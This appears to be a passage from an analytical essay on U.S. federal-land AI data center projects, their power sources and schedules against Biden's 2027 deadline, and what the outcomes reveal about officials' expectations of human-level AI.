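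| Site | Developer | Planned size | Power source | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 GW | 10 GW of new generation, 9.2 GW of it gas | Ceremony in March 2026; county terms not final in November |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield and NextEra | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers chosen July 2026; land lease unfinished in late August |
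| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, gas first and nuclear later | Chosen for lease talks, July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | 245 acres | Undecided | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Developer may build its own | Chosen for lease talks, March 2026 |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Developer may build its own | Chosen for lease talks, March 2026 |
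| Three bases in Alaska | Open to bids | About 4,700 acres | Undecided | Proposals invited, April 2026 |
| Nine more Army bases | Open to bids | Varies by base | Developer must generate its own | Proposals due January 2027 |

The three Energy Department projects with a developer total 12.8 GW, but Portsmouth accounts for nearly four-fifths of that. If Portsmouth failed, less than 3 GW of the department's planned capacity would remain.

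### How the results compare with the original calendar

| Step | Date in the January order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sites named | 28 February 2025 | Energy Department named 16 on 3 April 2025 |
| Proposals invited | 31 March 2025 | Savannah River in September 2025, Oak Ridge in October, Paducah in November |
| Winners chosen | 30 June 2025 | Portsmouth, Fort Bliss and Dugway in March 2026; Savannah River and Paducah in July 2026 |
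| Construction begun | 1 January 2026 | Ceremony at Portsmouth in March 2026; county still expected construction to begin in November |
| Full capacity | 31 December 2027 | First operation at Fort Bliss planned for fiscal 2027 and at Dugway for fiscal 2029; Paducah complete in 2031; Portsmouth about 2032 |

None of these projects is likely to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Fort Bliss comes closest. Fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027, so if the Army keeps to its schedule, some computers there will be running before Biden's date. But the Army promised only an initial capability, and it set that schedule before Carlyle had a lease.

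Some of the delay came from the policy change, since the government had to start again after July 2025. But Biden's schedule would probably have slipped anyway. He allowed three months between inviting proposals and choosing winners, while the Energy Department took about eight months at Paducah and ten at Savannah River. He allowed two years for construction, while Paducah is scheduled to take about five years from the selection of a developer.

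Judging by these schedules, relaxing Biden's clean power rule, which critics said made the 2027 target impossible, would probably not have allowed a site of several gigawatts to open on time. Trump dropped the rule and the department chose projects that rely mostly on gas, but gas plants, transmission lines and leases have still been slow, and the projects are due to finish years after 2027. The comparison is imperfect because Trump's officials had no 2027 deadline, and so had less reason to pick sites that could open quickly, and because Portsmouth is far larger than anything Biden's order required.

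Della Rocca had hoped that federal land would let companies avoid many local approvals. But SB Energy spent months negotiating with Pike County over taxes and payments, and NextEra's power still needed approval from Kentucky state regulators. Local politics had also become harder, and in an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. A company building on federal land may still want a county tax break and will usually need a connection to the local grid.

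### Private data centers and the five-gigawatt forecast

Meanwhile, companies kept building on private land. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is roughly three times the power of the enlarged Colossus 19 months earlier, which means power grew about 2.1-fold a year.

At that pace, the largest site would have about 2.5 GW at the beginning of 2028 and 5 GW at the end of that year, slightly later than Epoch AI's trend implies. Chhabra's "around 2028" is still possible if it means the end of the year. To reach 5 GW by the beginning of 2028, developers would have to raise the growth rate to about 3.5-fold a year. If a company trains on only half of its site, the largest training run will reach 5 GW about a year after the largest site does.

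Plans for five gigawatts are much rarer than plans for one or two, such as those for Abilene and Louisiana. Portsmouth is the clearest case of a plan that large. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, reported in *SoftBank построит 10-ГВт ИИ ЦОД и газовую электростанцию* that AEP Ohio expected to start delivering power there in 2029. Shillcock (2026) described six years of construction in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*. Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that an Energy Department official gave a slightly lower figure in October, about eight gigawatts over five years. If power arrives steadily from 2029 and reaches eight gigawatts in late 2031, the site will pass five in late 2030 or early 2031. Portsmouth, the largest site with a published plan, would then miss Chhabra's date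 by two years or more, and another site would have to grow unusually fast to meet it.

The forecast's estimate of demand has held up better than its date. In September 2024 OpenAI described five gigawatts as illustrative, and two years later it signed a lease for twice as much. A 20-year lease is better evidence of what a company wants than a document it gives to the White House, although OpenAI may still end up with less if SB Energy builds more slowly than planned. Nvidia's support for the first half of the project is also evidence of demand, but Nvidia is to be the exclusive chip supplier there and so gains from a large order. None of this tests Berkeley Lab's forecast for all American data centers.

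Companies did not need federal land to reach one gigawatt. The record site of 2026 stands on private land, and by late 2026 none of the federal projects had an operating data center. Federal land may matter more for a ten-gigawatt site, which needs thousands of acres, water and strong transmission lines in one place. An old uranium plant has all three because enrichment also used enormous amounts of power. Even there, it is unclear how much the land itself helped SB Energy, which also had Japanese money for the gas plants and a willing utility, and might have built something similar on a large private site.

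The most advanced models of 2026 also arrived before any five-gigawatt data center existed. The largest operating site had less than a fifth of that power, though a developer could have trained one model across several sites. AI was already affecting military decisions. Wilkins reports that the American military used an AI system to target hundreds of sites early in the war with Iran, and that commanders almost sent a team to seize a Chinese cargo ship after a chatbot falsely reported nuclear weapons on the ship's manifest. Both cases support the strategic expectation, but neither is evidence of human-level AI, since a system can matter a great deal to national security while making mistakes that few competent analysts would make.

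That order of events weakens the link between very large sites and powerful AI. Models that matter to national security did not require five gigawatts or the January order's sites, at least in 2026. Larger sites may still lead to better models, and officials in January 2025 could not have known how much developers would achieve with less power.

### What the outcome can show about beliefs in January 2025

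Even if a forecast comes true, the person who repeated it may not have believed it. Suppose a mayor widens a road after a company building a shopping mall tells her that traffic will double. If it does, the company made a good forecast, but voters cannot tell from the traffic count whether the mayor believed it or wanted the construction jobs.

The same is true of Chhabra's five-gigawatt figure. xAI would have built Colossus 2 whether or not he privately thought training sites would grow that much, so the growth should barely change anyone's estimate of what he believed. The evidence for his belief is still what he told reporters at the time.

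An accurate forecast is weak evidence that officials believed it. It counts for a little if it shows that they had good information, because people tend to believe well-supported forecasts. If a secret NSC estimate from 2024 predicted a one-gigawatt site in November 2026, that would suggest careful work by people who took scaling seriously. But the public trend in computing already pointed to gigawatt sites, so predicting one took no special insight. A failed forecast would be just as hard to interpret. If developers lose interest in larger training runs in 2027, Chhabra will have been wrong, but he may still have believed his forecast.

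The point applies even more to human-level AI, because the officials made no shared, dated forecast of it that events could confirm. The January order would have had the same text if AI progress had stalled that spring, so the models of 2026, however impressive, don't show that the officials who wrote it saw them coming.

Trump's decision to keep the land offer is also weak evidence of what Biden's officials expected of AI, because it came six months later from officials who had their own reasons to lease land for data centers. In the July order, Trump wrote of a "golden age for American manufacturing" and put data centers among several large industrial plans. The Energy Department wanted new uses for old nuclear sites, the Army wanted backup power, and the Portsmouth project helped carry out a trade agreement with Japan.

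If anything, the adoption makes the original offer a slightly weaker sign of short timelines, because it shows that a government with quite different aims could find the same offer attractive. The reader in the earlier example guessed a 0.4 probability that officials who did not expect human-level AI soon would issue such an order. If Trump's example led her to raise that to 0.5, her estimate of the probability that Biden's officials expected human-level AI soon would fall from 33 percent to 29. She should make that change only if she thinks Trump's officials did not themselves expect human-level AI within a few years, and she cannot tell from the July order whether they did.
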